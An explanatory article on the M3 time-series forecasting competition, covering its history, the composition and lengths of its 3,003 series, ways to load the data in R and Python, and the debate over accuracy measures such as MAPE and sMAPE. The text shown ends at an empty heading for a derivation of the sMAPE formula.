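# The M3 forecasting competition: its data and the sMAPE and MASE accuracy measures

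## What the M3 competition was and what it asked forecasters to do

The M3 competition was a large comparison of methods for forecasting time series, and the third contest named with Spyros Makridakis's initial. Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, of the French business school INSEAD, ran it in 1998 and published the results in *The M3-competition* (2000), an article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Participants received the past values of 3,003 series, most of them from business, economics, finance and demography, and forecast the values that came next. Makridakis and Hibon then measured how far the forecasts of 24 methods were from the actual values. The International Institute of Forecasters publishes the series and the forecasts of all 24 methods, and researchers still test new methods on the series.

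### A series, its two parts and the naive forecasts

A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a firm's sales in each quarter. To test a forecasting method, a researcher splits a past series in two. The forecaster sees the earlier values, called the training part, and the researcher holds back the final values, called the test part, to score the forecasts. The horizon (h) is the number of periods ahead that the forecaster has to predict.

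Here is an invented series of quarterly sales, much shorter than most of those in M3:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | training |
| 2 | 44 | 66 | 88 | 54 | training |
| 3 | 48 | 70 | 95 | 60 | test |

Sales peak in the third quarter of each year, so the series has a seasonal pattern. Its seasonal period (m), the number of observations in one cycle, is 4. The simplest forecast, called the naive forecast, ignores this pattern and repeats the last value of the training part, here 54, for every period ahead. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the previous cycle. If the training part has n values, the naive forecast for h periods ahead is $\hat{y}_{n+h} = y_n$, and the seasonal naive forecast is $\hat{y}_{n+h} = y_{n+h-m}$ for horizons up to one cycle. For longer horizons, the seasonal naive forecast keeps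 repeating the last cycle of the training part.

| Year 3 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (y) | 48 | 70 | 95 | 60 | |
| Naive forecast (ŷ) | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | |
| Error (y − ŷ) | −6 | 16 | 41 | 6 | 17.25 |
| Seasonal naive forecast (ŷ) | 44 | 66 | 88 | 54 | |
| Error (y − ŷ) | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.25 |

The error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The seasonal naive errors are all positive because sales are growing and the method doesn't account for growth.

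M3 used a related benchmark, Naive2, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value, and puts the pattern back. In the training part above, the fourth quarter runs about 14% below the average for its year and the third about 39% above it. Dividing the last value, 54, by 0.86 gives an adjusted level of about 62.8, and multiplying that by 1.39 gives a third-quarter forecast of about 87. A method that cannot beat a forecast of this kind adds no accuracy, and some respected methods turned out in the 1970s to be no more accurate than such forecasts.

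### The competitions before M3

In 1979 Makridakis and Hibon compared a range of methods on 111 series and presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society in London. Simple methods did at least as well as elaborate ones. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that Naive2 was on average 1.4% more accurate than the Box-Jenkins method, the favourite of statisticians at the time. Box-Jenkins is a procedure for choosing an ARIMA model, which predicts each value of a series from its earlier values and earlier errors.

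Many in the audience did not believe the result. *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, by the statistician Rob Hyndman, quotes Chris Chatfield's suggestion in the printed discussion that it reflected the skill of the analysts, who were "more at home with simple procedures". The objection had some merit, since one person had run every method. The obvious remedy was to let specialists run their own methods.

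*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the first M competition's forecasts, made by 24 methods for up to 1,001 series. The organisers filled quotas to get a spread of sources, types and dates, so the series were not a random sample. Box-Jenkins took its expert more than an hour per series, and for that method and two others the organisers accepted forecasts for a subset of 111. The article gives five accuracy measures, with MAPE first. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each absolute error by the actual value, averages the results and multiplies by 100. On the sales series above, it is 22.1 for the naive forecast and 7.9 for the seasonal naive one. MAPE can become very large when an actual value is close to zero, and the organisers left out a few series on which a MAPE had passed 1,000%.

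M2, whose results appeared in 1993, had only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six macroeconomic, and unlike the first contest, it ran in real time. According to *The M2-competition*, five forecasters received data up to September and forecast each of the next 15 months, to December of the following year. A year later they received the new figures and forecast again. They could use their own view of the economy and ask the companies for more information. The *M2 competition* page of the University of Nicosia, where Makridakis later worked, describes the results as statistically identical to those of the first contest.

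### Aims, methods and procedure

M3 went back to the 1982 format, with past values and little else, and tripled the number of series. Makridakis and Hibon called it "a final attempt by the authors to settle the accuracy issue". (Hyndman remarks that it is brave of any academic to say so, and Makridakis has organised further competitions since.) They wanted to see whether the earlier findings held on a larger set of data, and to bring in newer kinds of method, in particular neural networks and expert systems. The 24 methods fall into six families:

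| Family | How it forecasts | Methods in M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | carries forward the latest level of the series, with no trend | Naive2, single exponential smoothing |
| Explicit trend | estimates a level and a trend, and extends both | Holt, Winters, damped trend, Robust-Trend, PP-Autocast, Theta-sm, and an average of single, Holt and damped smoothing |
| Decomposition | splits the series into components, projects each and recombines them | Theta |
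| ARIMA and relatives | fits a model of how each value depends on earlier ones | automatic Box-Jenkins, three versions of Autobox, two of AAM, ARARMA |
| Expert systems | uses rules or tests to choose or weight simpler methods | ForecastPro, ForecastX, SmartFcs, rule-based forecasting, two Flores-Pearce systems |
| Neural networks | learns a flexible nonlinear function of past values | one automated network |

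Exponential smoothing, which appears in several rows, is a weighted average of past values in which older values get less weight. Damping gradually flattens a trend instead of letting it continue indefinitely. The only neural network came from Balkin and Ord (2000), in *Automatic neural network modeling for univariate time series*. It did rather poorly, but one entry is little evidence about neural networks in general.

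The organisers sent out the training parts and withheld the test parts. Participants returned one number for each period to be forecast, which meant six for a yearly series, eight for a quarterly one and eighteen for a monthly one. The organisers did not ask for prediction intervals, the ranges within which a forecaster expects the actual value to fall.

Adya, Collopy and colleagues (2000) describe entering the competition in *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge*. Their expert system combined simple extrapolations according to features of each series. Identifying some of those features required knowledge of the subject, such as whether outside forces were pushing the quantity up or down. The team had little such information about the M3 series, several of which were labelled only "Sales". They therefore treated the outside forces as unknown for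 every series and made the system more cautious, damping the trend in yearly series by 40% instead of the original 5%. They also estimated that coding the features of so many series by hand would take more than 200 hours, so they wrote routines to detect six of the ten features automatically. Hibon calculated seasonal factors for the series that seemed to need them and offered them to every competitor. Adya and colleagues tried these factors, saw no overall gain and went back to their own adjustment.

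M3 tested mostly automatic extrapolation of numbers, with little information about what they measured. This is much like how a company forecasts stock for thousands of items, but unlike how a finance ministry forecasts.

### The five accuracy measures

The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page lists five measures:

- sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, is the average of the absolute error divided by the mean of actual and forecast, times 100.
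- Average ranking orders the methods from best to worst on each forecast and averages each method's places.
- The median symmetric absolute percentage error takes the middle value of the same percentage errors instead of their mean, so a few huge errors do little to it.
- Percentage better is the share of forecasts on which a method has a smaller error than a chosen rival.
- The median relative absolute error divides each absolute error by the error of a benchmark (Naive2 in M3) for the same period, and takes the middle value.

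On the sales series, the seasonal naive forecast is closer than the plain naive forecast in three of the four quarters and ties in the last, so it scores 75 on percentage better. Its four relative errors are 0.67, 0.25, 0.17 and 1.00, with a median of 0.46. Percentage better ignores how much closer a forecast is. The median relative error takes this into account, but it would be the same if the seasonal naive forecast's advantage in the third quarter had been somewhat smaller.

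MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, was not among the five accuracy measures used in M3. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed it in 2006, so every MASE figure for an M3 entrant was calculated later from the stored forecasts. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) includes such a calculation. It gives MAPE as the measure for the first competition and sMAPE as the measure for M3, and says that forecasters have still not agreed on a best one.

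### The organisers' conclusions and the commentaries of 2001

Makridakis and Hibon concluded that M3 bore out the four main findings of the first competition:

1. Complex or statistically sophisticated methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.
2. The ranking of the methods changes with the accuracy measure.
3. A combination of methods is on average more accurate than the methods that go into it.
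4. How well a method does depends on the horizon.

The first of these has drawn the most argument. Hyndman notes that the two methods he considers the best in M3 did not look simple. One was Theta, which its inventors had described in a complicated and confusing way. It was not until 2003 that Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that it amounts to exponential smoothing combined with a straight-line trend. The other was ForecastPro, a commercial package that uses a statistical criterion to choose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. The finding still holds as worded, because it says only that complex methods are "not necessarily" more accurate, and many elaborate entries did no better than plain smoothing. M3 gives less support to the popular version, that simple methods win. Makridakis and Petropoulos still count Theta as simple, but they also write that M4, the next competition, proved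 that complex methods could be much more accurate.

One commentator noticed that the organisers had also not tested whether the differences in averages and ranks could be due to chance. Koning and colleagues (2005) later ran these tests in *The M3 Competition* and found that the methods differed significantly in accuracy.

The *International Journal of Forecasting* printed a set of commentaries on M3 in 2001, and several of them took up the larger matter of what a competition can teach. Armstrong (2001), in *Should We Redesign Forecasting Competitions?*, admired the M competitions for their open calls, large samples and independent scoring on common data. He did not think M3 could do what its organisers had hoped, which was to explain what makes forecasts accurate. Every entry is a bundle of procedures: one for seasonality, one for outliers, one for the trend, and so on. When one bundle beats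 another, nobody can tell which procedure did the work. With the commercial packages it is worse, since M3 did not require their makers to disclose the methods in full. (Armstrong thought this a reasonable price for getting the firms to compete.)

As an alternative to competitions, Armstrong proposed starting from one good published model, changing a single procedure, and running both versions on the same data. Researchers would also state in advance the conditions under which they expected the change to help. This is ordinary experimental control, and it would cost far less than a competition. For the base model, he suggested rule-based forecasting, which he had helped develop and had entered in M3. Its public rules are a good reason to choose it, but a change that improves one base model might not help another.

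Clements and Hendry (2001), in *Explaining the results of the M3 forecasting competition*, used economic theory to explain the four findings. They rejected Makridakis and Hibon's complaint that theoretical statisticians ignored the evidence, citing two books and more than a dozen papers of their own. The competitions' results differed from what theory predicts for a stationary series, meaning roughly one whose average and variability stay the same over time. For such a series, a model that captures the process well should forecast best at every horizon, and averaging it with other models should gain nothing. Clements and Hendry argued that economies are not stationary, because laws, technologies, institutions and fashions change, and a change can shift the average level of a series away from the level built into the model. A model that fitted the past very closely then keeps missing in the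 same direction, while a cruder method that adapts quickly to recent values recovers.

The account fits the success of simple methods and combinations of methods, but M3 does not test it. The organisers broke down their results by type of data and forecast horizon, not by whether a shift had occurred near the start of the test period.

Hyndman's commentary, "It's time to move from 'what' to 'why'", argued that the competitions had shown which methods forecast well and that the next step was to explain why. Robert Fildes, a co-author of the 1982 study, had by then become what he calls a "competition sceptic". In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, he writes that such contests demand so much of organisers and entrants that they often lack clear research questions. Makridakis and his co-authors kept the format and looked for ways to broaden it. *The future of forecasting competitions*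 (2021) proposes a forecasting "athlon", in which entrants would face several different kinds of challenges.

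## The 3,003 series: categories, lengths and forecast horizons

Makridakis and Hibon chose the M3 series by quota, as in the first competition, to cover several kinds of data and several intervals between observations. Every series therefore has two labels. One is its frequency, which is yearly, quarterly, monthly or "other". The second is its domain: micro (mostly figures from single firms), industry (a whole branch of business), macro (a national economy), finance, demographic or, once again, "other". The International Institute of Forecasters gives the number of series in each combination:

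| Domain | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 146 | 204 | 474 | 4 | 828 |
| Industry | 102 | 83 | 334 | 0 | 519 |
| Macro | 83 | 336 | 312 | 0 | 731 |
| Finance | 58 | 76 | 145 | 29 | 308 |
| Demographic | 245 | 57 | 111 | 0 | 413 |
| Other | 11 | 0 | 52 | 141 | 204 |
| Total | 645 | 756 | 1,428 | 174 | 3,003 |

The mix of domains differs greatly by frequency. Demographic series make up 38% of the yearly data (245 of 645) but only about 8% of the quarterly and monthly data. Macro series make up 44% of the quarterly data (336 of 756) and 13% of the yearly data. Micro series are the largest group in the monthly data, and nearly two thirds of all industry series are monthly.

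A method that excels on the yearly data may therefore do so because of the demographic series, since populations tend to change slowly and smoothly, rather than because the data are yearly. Comparing methods within one cell of the table, such as yearly micro, avoids this problem. Of the 20 cells that contain any series, 17 contain more than 50, which is enough for a rough comparison. Even within a cell, the series have little to do with one another. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021), in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*, count M3 among collections of "mostly unrelated single time series", unlike, for example, the sales of all products in one shop.

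### Horizons and the number of forecasts

The horizon depends only on the frequency. Multiplying it by the number of series gives the number of forecasts that a method has to make to cover all of M3:

| Frequency | Series | Share of series | Horizon (h) | Forecasts | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 21% | 6 | 3,870 | 10% |
| Quarterly | 756 | 25% | 8 | 6,048 | 16% |
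| Monthly | 1,428 | 48% | 18 | 25,704 | 69% |
| Other | 174 | 6% | 8 | 1,392 | 4% |
| Total | 3,003 | | | 37,014 | |

Monthly data make up just under half of the series but more than two thirds of the forecasts, because each monthly series has 18 of them. The 474 monthly micro series account for 8,532 forecasts, over twice as many as all the yearly series together. Monthly data therefore have more weight in an overall score that averages over forecasts than in one that averages over series.

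Monthly series account for most of the forecasts in the first competition and M4, as they do in M3. By the counts of Godahewa and colleagues, 62% of the series in the first competition were monthly, which works out to 80% of the forecasts. M4 has 100,000 series and almost the same mix as M3, with 48% of the series and 68% of the forecasts monthly. All three competitions used horizons of 6 for yearly data, 8 for quarterly data and 18 for monthly data.

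The mix of series also changes with the forecast horizon. All 3,003 series have forecasts for the first six periods. The yearly series then drop out, leaving 2,358 series for periods seven and eight, and only the 1,428 monthly series have forecasts for periods nine to eighteen. A curve of average error against horizon for the whole of M3 can therefore bend after the sixth and eighth periods because the series included have changed. Measuring how accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens requires looking at a single frequency. Six periods ahead also means six years for a yearly series but half a year for a monthly one.

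The 37,014 forecasts from each method are not independent tests. Each method forecast a series once, from the end of its training data, so a sudden fall in sales just after that point can make all eighteen forecasts for a monthly series less accurate. The number of series, 3,003, is therefore a better guide to the sample size than the number of forecasts when judging how much of a difference between two methods is luck.

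### How long the series are

The organisers wanted enough past values in every series to build an adequate model, so they set a minimum length for each frequency. OpenML (2024), a public repository of datasets, reproduces their description along with its copy of the yearly data. The minimum was 14 values for a yearly series, 16 for a quarterly one, 48 for a monthly one and 60 for the "other" group. Godahewa and colleagues list the shortest and longest series as they stand in the archive, with the test part included. Subtracting the horizon from their figures gives the length of the training part:

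| Frequency | Minimum set by the organisers | Training part, shortest to longest | Median | Whole series, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 14 | 14 to 41 | 19 | 20 to 47 |
| Quarterly | 16 | 16 to 64 | 44 | 24 to 72 |
| Monthly | 48 | 48 to 126 | 115 | 66 to 144 |
| Other | 60 | 63 to 96 | 63 | 71 to 104 |

This explains why two sources give different lengths for the M3 series. The guide to Mcomp, a package for the statistical language R that contains the M3 data, gives 14 to 126 observations, while the Monash archive gives 20 to 144. Both ranges are correct. The guide's range covers only the training parts, from the shortest yearly one to the longest monthly one, and adding their forecast horizons of 6 and 18 gives the archive's range. The ranges for the first competition's data differ in the same way, with 9 to 132 in the guide and 15 to 150 in the archive.

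For the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, the minimum number of training values plus the forecast horizon equals the published length of the shortest series: 14 + 6 = 20, 16 + 8 = 24 and 48 + 18 = 66. For the "other" series, the sum is 60 + 8 = 68, but the shortest series has 71 values. The organisers required at least 60 training values, and the shortest series they chose had 63.

The medians come from the organisers' description, which doesn't state whether they include the test part. They must exclude it, because the yearly median is 19 and even the shortest yearly series has 20 values in total. For the "other" series, the median and the minimum are both 63, so at least half of them have exactly 63 training values. This suggests that many of these series came from the same source.

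M3 provides more data per series than the first competition, where the shortest training parts had nine yearly, ten quarterly or 30 monthly values. Still, half of the yearly series have 19 values or fewer from which to make six forecasts. So few values are unlikely to be enough to estimate a model with many parameters unless it can also learn from other series. The shortest quarterly and monthly series cover four years, so a seasonal pattern has to be estimated from four observations of each season. A typical monthly series, however, has over nine years of data.

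### The "other" series

The 174 series in the "other" column of the first table have a horizon of eight, but the organisers' table does not give the interval between their observations. *M3 Other Dataset* (2020), the Monash archive's file of these series, describes them only as not yearly, quarterly or monthly. The University of Nicosia writes that M3 included "yearly, quarterly, monthly, daily, and other data", which would make some of them daily, but no published table has a separate daily group. Four of the series are in the micro domain, 29 are in finance, and the remaining 141 are also "other" by domain, so their labels give neither the interval nor the subject.

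Forecasting software usually needs an interval and a seasonal period (m) anyway, and its makers have filled the gap in different ways:

- Mcomp's guide describes all M3 series as non-seasonal, quarterly or monthly, which leaves the "other" series among the non-seasonal ones, with m = 1.
- Nixtla's *module datasetsforecast.m3*, a loader for the programming language Python, marks them as daily, also with m = 1. The loader returns a date for every value, so it has to assume some interval.
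- Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, list them with m = 4.

None of the three gives a reason. The 4 may come from the quarterly series, which have the same horizon. Calling the series daily fits the Nicosia description, but daily data with a seasonal pattern would normally have a period of 7, or 5 for working days. The loader's m = 1 therefore assumes no seasonality, which is the most cautious choice while the interval is unknown.

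The choice of m affects any score that involves a seasonal forecast. On a series that rises steadily, a MASE scale based on m = 4 is four times as large as one based on m = 1. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) first applied MASE to M3 in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They scaled the errors of every series by those of the plain one-step naive forecast, so their scaling did not depend on m. Anyone who reports a seasonal MASE should state the period used for these 174 series.

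The "other" series are also unusually easy to forecast. In experiments by Wolff and colleagues, an automatic form of exponential smoothing had an sMAPE of 4.3 on them, compared with 10.1 on the quarterly series, 16.3 on the monthly and 19.7 on the yearly. These experiments used longer test parts than M3 did, so the figures are not comparable with the competition's results. Leaving out the "other" series, as a study of seasonal methods might, tends to raise a method's average error.

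### The data files and how to load them

The International Institute of Forecasters distributes the data as two spreadsheets, one with the series (M3C.xls) and one with the forecasts of the 24 methods. M3C.xls has a sheet for each frequency. Each row holds one series, with its values and descriptive columns that include its category, starting year, total number of values (N) and number of values to be forecast (NF). The last NF values are the test set.

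In R, Mcomp does the splitting. Hyndman (2018), in *Data from the M-Competitions*, the package's manual, describes M3 as a list of 3,003 entries, each with these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `sn`, `st` | name of the series; its number within its frequency, such as Y1 or Q20 |
| `period`, `type` | frequency and domain |
| `description` | short description |
| `x`, `n` | training part and its length |
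| `xx`, `h` | test part and its length, which is the horizon |

The package's `n` is the length of the training part, while the spreadsheet's N is the length of the whole series. Using one in place of the other misplaces every split by 6, 8 or 18 values.

The following commands load the data and repeat the checks made above by hand:

```r
install.packages("Mcomp")
library(Mcomp)

M3                      # prints the table of frequency by domain
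M3[[1]]$x               # training part of the first series
M3[[1]]$xx              # its test part

p <- sapply(M3, function(s) s$period)
n <- sapply(M3, function(s) length(s$x))
h <- sapply(M3, function(s) length(s$xx))

tapply(n, p, range)     # lengths of the training parts
tapply(n + h, p, range) # lengths of the whole series
tapply(h, p, sum)       # number of forecasts by frequency
sum(h)                  # 37014
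```

In a complete copy of the data, the training part of each series has 14 to 41 values for yearly data, 16 to 64 for quarterly, 48 to 126 for monthly and 63 to 96 for "other". A copy with fewer than 37,014 test values in total is missing some test values or whole series.

In the package, `subset(M3, "monthly")` returns the monthly series and `subset(M3, "monthly", "micro")` returns the monthly micro series. "Other" is the name of both a frequency and a domain. `subset(M3, "other")` selects by frequency and returns 174 series, while `subset(M3, "allother")` selects by domain and returns 204. The two groups have 141 series in common.

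A second object, `M3Forecast`, contains the competitors' forecasts. It has one table for each method, with a row for each series and a column for each of the 18 periods ahead. A yearly series fills the first six columns, and the rest are marked as missing. The example code in Hyndman's manual also allows for rows with no forecasts. Before comparing two methods, one should therefore check that both cover the same series, since a method with no forecasts for some of the difficult ones would look better than it is.

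The other common archives store each series in one piece and leave the split to the user. The Monash archive has a text file for each frequency, in a format of its own with the extension .tsf. A few lines at the top describe the dataset, and each series then takes up one line, with its name and other attributes followed by all its values. OpenML's copy is a long table with one row for each value, and its makers dropped the columns N and NF, so the user has to know that the last six values of every yearly series are the test part. Nixtla's loader returns a similar table. In Python, the monthly data can be loaded and split like this:

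```python
from datasetsforecast.m3 import M3

df, *_ = M3.load(directory="data", group="Monthly")
test = df.groupby("unique_id").tail(18)
train = df.drop(test.index)
```

The forecast horizon is 18 periods for monthly series, 6 for yearly series, and 8 for quarterly and other series. In R, the `combine_training_test` function from the tscompdata package joins the training and test parts of a series.

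Some papers that use the M3 data split it differently from the competition. Wolff and colleagues held back the final three forecast horizons of each series, the first for tuning their models and the other two for testing. That removes 24 values from each quarterly series, which is the full length of the shortest one. Their neural networks learn from many series at once, so it doesn't matter if a few series have no training values. But the resulting scores measure performance on a different task from the one M3's entrants faced. The length of the test part is one of the first things to check in a paper that reports "results on M3".

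### Positive values, repeated values and errors

Every value in M3 is positive, and the organisers replaced any negative forecast with zero. This protected the percentage errors, which are unstable near zero. A new method's forecasts should follow the same rule when compared with the published results, because a trend line fitted to a declining series can easily drop below zero within eighteen months.

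M3 contains no zeros, so it has no intermittent series, which are series with no sales or events in many periods. Spare parts and slow-selling goods often produce such data. Wolff and colleagues also counted erratic series, a stock-control term for series whose values vary widely in size. These make up 10% of the yearly series, 2% of the monthly, 1% of the quarterly and none of the "other" ones. In a tourism dataset they also used, 51% of the monthly series are erratic. The 10% for yearly data probably reflects growth as much as noise, since a quantity that rises tenfold over 30 years also varies widely in size.

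A series may contain repeated values. A naive forecast makes no error when the next value is the same, so a series that stays constant for most of its training part has a very small MASE scale. Godahewa and colleagues computed descriptive features for each series in most of their datasets, including M3, and made them public. One of these, "flat spots", is the length of the longest run of values within a single band when the range of the series is divided into ten equal bands, so it also counts stretches where the values change only slightly.

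Neither the Mcomp manual nor OpenML's description lists any duplicates or faulty values in M3. That may only mean that nobody recorded them there. A few more lines of R look for zeros, long runs and exact copies:

```r
whole <- lapply(M3, function(s) c(s$x, s$xx))

min(unlist(whole)) > 0                            # TRUE if all are positive
runs <- sapply(M3, function(s) max(rle(as.numeric(s$x))$lengths))
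head(sort(runs, decreasing = TRUE), 20)           # longest runs of one value
sum(duplicated(whole))                            # exact copies
```

The last line finds only series that are identical from beginning to end. It would miss two series that record the same quantity in different units, or a quarterly series that is the sum of a monthly one. Such near-copies have little effect when a method treats each series separately. They matter more for a model trained on all series together, because it could learn from one copy the values it has to forecast in the other.

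The dates may be wrong. In Mcomp's version of the first competition, the first series is the turnover of the French carmaker Renault, and its test part is dated 1994 to 1999, although the organisers published the results in 1982. Even if M3's own dates are right, its series do not all cover the same period. OpenML's yearly file contains 191 different dates, while no yearly series has more than 47 values. Splitting every series at the same calendar year would require a new test set. Neither sMAPE nor MASE uses the dates, so a wrong date does not change a score on the original split.

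Hyndman recalculated the sMAPE of several entrants from the data and forecasts in Mcomp and usually got slightly lower values than those published in 2000. For the Theta method, he got 12.76 instead of 13.01. He writes that he doesn't know why. A user whose results differ from the published ones by a few tenths may therefore still have a correct copy of the data.

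## Computing sMAPE, and why the organisers chose it

Makridakis and Hibon had to reduce each method's 37,014 forecasts to a few numbers, although the series were in many different units. An average of raw errors depends on those units. In the invented sales series, the seasonal naive forecast has a mean absolute error of 5.25. If those sales are in thousands, recording them as single items would raise the error to 5,250, and this one series would outweigh most others in an average. Squaring the errors increases the imbalance, because errors a thousand times as large then count a million times as much.

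The first competition ran into this problem. Its results included squared errors averaged over all the series, and in 1986 Arnold Zellner named a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of such an average. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, report that Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking. Yet RMSE had been the most popular choice among 145 forecasting experts in a survey of the early 1980s, and academics liked it more than practitioners did.

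### The 1992 debate on error measures

Armstrong and Collopy tested RMSE against five measures that do not depend on units. They took forecasts for 90 yearly and 101 quarterly series from the first competition and divided each set into five subsamples. In every subsample they ranked the methods (11 for yearly data, 13 for quarterly) by each measure. A reliable measure should put the methods in much the same order each time. They also averaged the six rankings on the full samples into a consensus and checked how closely each measure agreed with it. Both columns of results are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

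| Measure | How it combines the errors | Agreement between subsamples | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | square root of the mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Median absolute percentage error | middle value of the percentage errors | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | mean of the percentage errors | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean relative absolute error | geometric mean of the errors divided by those of the naive forecast | 0.53 | 0.89 |
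| Median relative absolute error | middle value of the same ratios | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Percentage better | share of forecasts closer than the naive forecast | 0.70 | 0.69 |

RMSE did badly on both tests. Armstrong and Collopy calculated that, for one-year-ahead forecasts, RMSE would need 170 series and MAPE 49 to match the statistical significance that the "percentage better" measure reached with 18.

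MAPE did rather well, but Armstrong and Collopy rated it lower because it favours forecasts that are too low. For choosing between methods, they recommended the median relative absolute error when there are few series and the median absolute percentage error when there are many. For tuning a single model, they preferred the geometric mean of the relative absolute error, since a median may not change when the model improves slightly.

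Robert Fildes, in an article published alongside theirs, preferred the geometric root mean squared error. It multiplies the squared errors and takes a root, whereas RMSE adds them, so a few huge errors have much less influence. Changing the units multiplies every method's result by the same factor, so the ratio between any two methods' results stays the same. Its drawback is that a single exact forecast makes the whole measure zero.

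In *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) replied to five commentaries on the two articles. Dennis Ahlburg, who worked on population forecasts, thought MAPE had done better in the tests than Armstrong and Collopy acknowledged. He also gave less weight to the consensus, because judging measures by their agreement with it penalises any that capture something different. He had looked through 17 papers on population forecasting, of which ten used MAPE and none justified its choice of measure. Patrick Thompson observed that the contestants were converging on relative error, which is one method's error divided by another's.

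Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy rejected the search for a best measure because any average of errors throws away information. They wanted researchers to study the joint distribution of forecasts and actual values instead. Armstrong and Collopy answered that they had made about 500 test runs while developing rule-based forecasting and could hardly have digested more statistics for each one. They also warned that a researcher with many measures to choose from can pick those that support a prior belief, which they said had happened in the arguments over the first competition. They advised choosing and justifying the measure before seeing the results.

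The choice of accuracy measure matters less when there are many series. When Armstrong and Collopy increased the number of yearly series from 18 to 90, the average correlation between the rankings from different measures rose from 0.34 to 0.68. Cerqueira et al. (2025) likewise write in *ModelRadar* that most measures rank the same model first when the sample is large enough. Even with M3's 3,003 series, though, the ranking of methods depended on the measure.

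In 1993, Clements and Hendry proposed a new measure based on squared errors. Fildes (1995) replied in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* that earlier studies had already shown mean squared error to be unsuitable for comparing forecasting methods.

### Makridakis's case against MAPE

Makridakis kept percentage errors but changed the denominator. In *Accuracy measures*, Makridakis (1993) objected that MAPE penalises a forecast above the actual value more than one the same distance below it. *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, gives Makridakis's example. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the percentage error is 50/150, or 33%. If the two values are swapped, the forecast is still off by 50, but the percentage error is 50/100, or 50%.

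Hyndman and Koehler got the direction of this bias wrong in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, where they said that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily. Hyndman later corrected this to negative errors, which occur when the forecast is too high.

The bias matters because it can affect which method a researcher chooses. With positive data, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, which happens when the forecast is zero, while a forecast that is too high has no such limit. Suppose the actual value is equally likely to be 100 or 150, and three methods forecast 100, 125 and 150. Their expected scores are:

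| Forecast | Mean absolute error | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 125 | 25 | 20.8 | 20.2 |
| 150 | 25 | 25.0 | 20.0 |

The three forecasts have the same mean absolute error, but the lowest one scores clearly best on MAPE. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, describes this as a systematic bias towards methods that predict too little. He adds that few practitioners know of the bias, although surveys show that businesses use MAPE more than any other measure.

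sMAPE divides the error by the mean of the actual value and the forecast. In both of Makridakis's cases that mean is 125, so sMAPE gives 50/125, or 40%. Exchanging the actual value and the forecast no longer changes the result, and in the table the preference for the lowest forecast disappears. This symmetry depends on changing the actual value along with the direction of the error, as Makridakis's example does. When the actual value is held fixed, MAPE is symmetric and sMAPE is not, as Goodwin and Lawton objected in 1999.

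Tofallis recommends a different remedy, the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value, which has the same kind of symmetry. For a forecast of 150 and an actual value of 100, the logarithm is 0.405, close to sMAPE's 0.40. The two measures differ more for large errors. If the forecast is ten times the actual value, the logarithm is 2.30 and the sMAPE term is 1.64. The sMAPE term cannot exceed 2, however large the forecast becomes.

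MAPE's weaknesses still affect current research. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained forecasting model, with classical methods on simulated series. In one group, every series contained a zero, so MAPE could not be computed for any of them. In another, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE (2.36) and an automatic ARIMA model the third lowest (2.86), but the ARIMA model had the lowest MASE for all but the shortest series. The paper attributes this to MAPE's asymmetry. That may be only part of the explanation, because MAPE, unlike MASE, also gives more weight to errors in periods when the actual value is low.

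### Documented and likely reasons for the choice

The asymmetry of MAPE is the best-documented reason, since Makridakis had argued the point in print seven years before the M3 results appeared. Further evidence comes from *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from INSEAD, the organisers' school. It evaluates all the major measures on two statistical criteria and two that concern users, and finds that none is better than all the others. It favours symmetric MAPE and mean squared error for reporting a particular method's results, and the difference between the method's MAPE and that of Naive2 for comparing a method with a benchmark.

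The other likely reasons are inferences. Some MAPEs in the first competition had exceeded 1,000%. With sMAPE, an error cannot exceed 200% as long as the actual value is positive and the forecast is not negative, so no series can distort the average to that extent. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen give a similar reason in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*: researchers changed the denominator because MAPE becomes infinite when an actual value is zero. This reason fits sMAPE's later popularity better than its use in M3, where every value is positive. The organisers may also have wanted to stay close to MAPE, which they had used before and which business readers knew.

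Under Armstrong and Collopy's advice for a large set of series, M3 would have used the median absolute percentage error. It reported a symmetric version of that measure, along with the median relative absolute error and percentage better. M3 therefore used much of what the 1992 debate had recommended, although its best-known score, sMAPE, is a mean.

### A derivation of the formula

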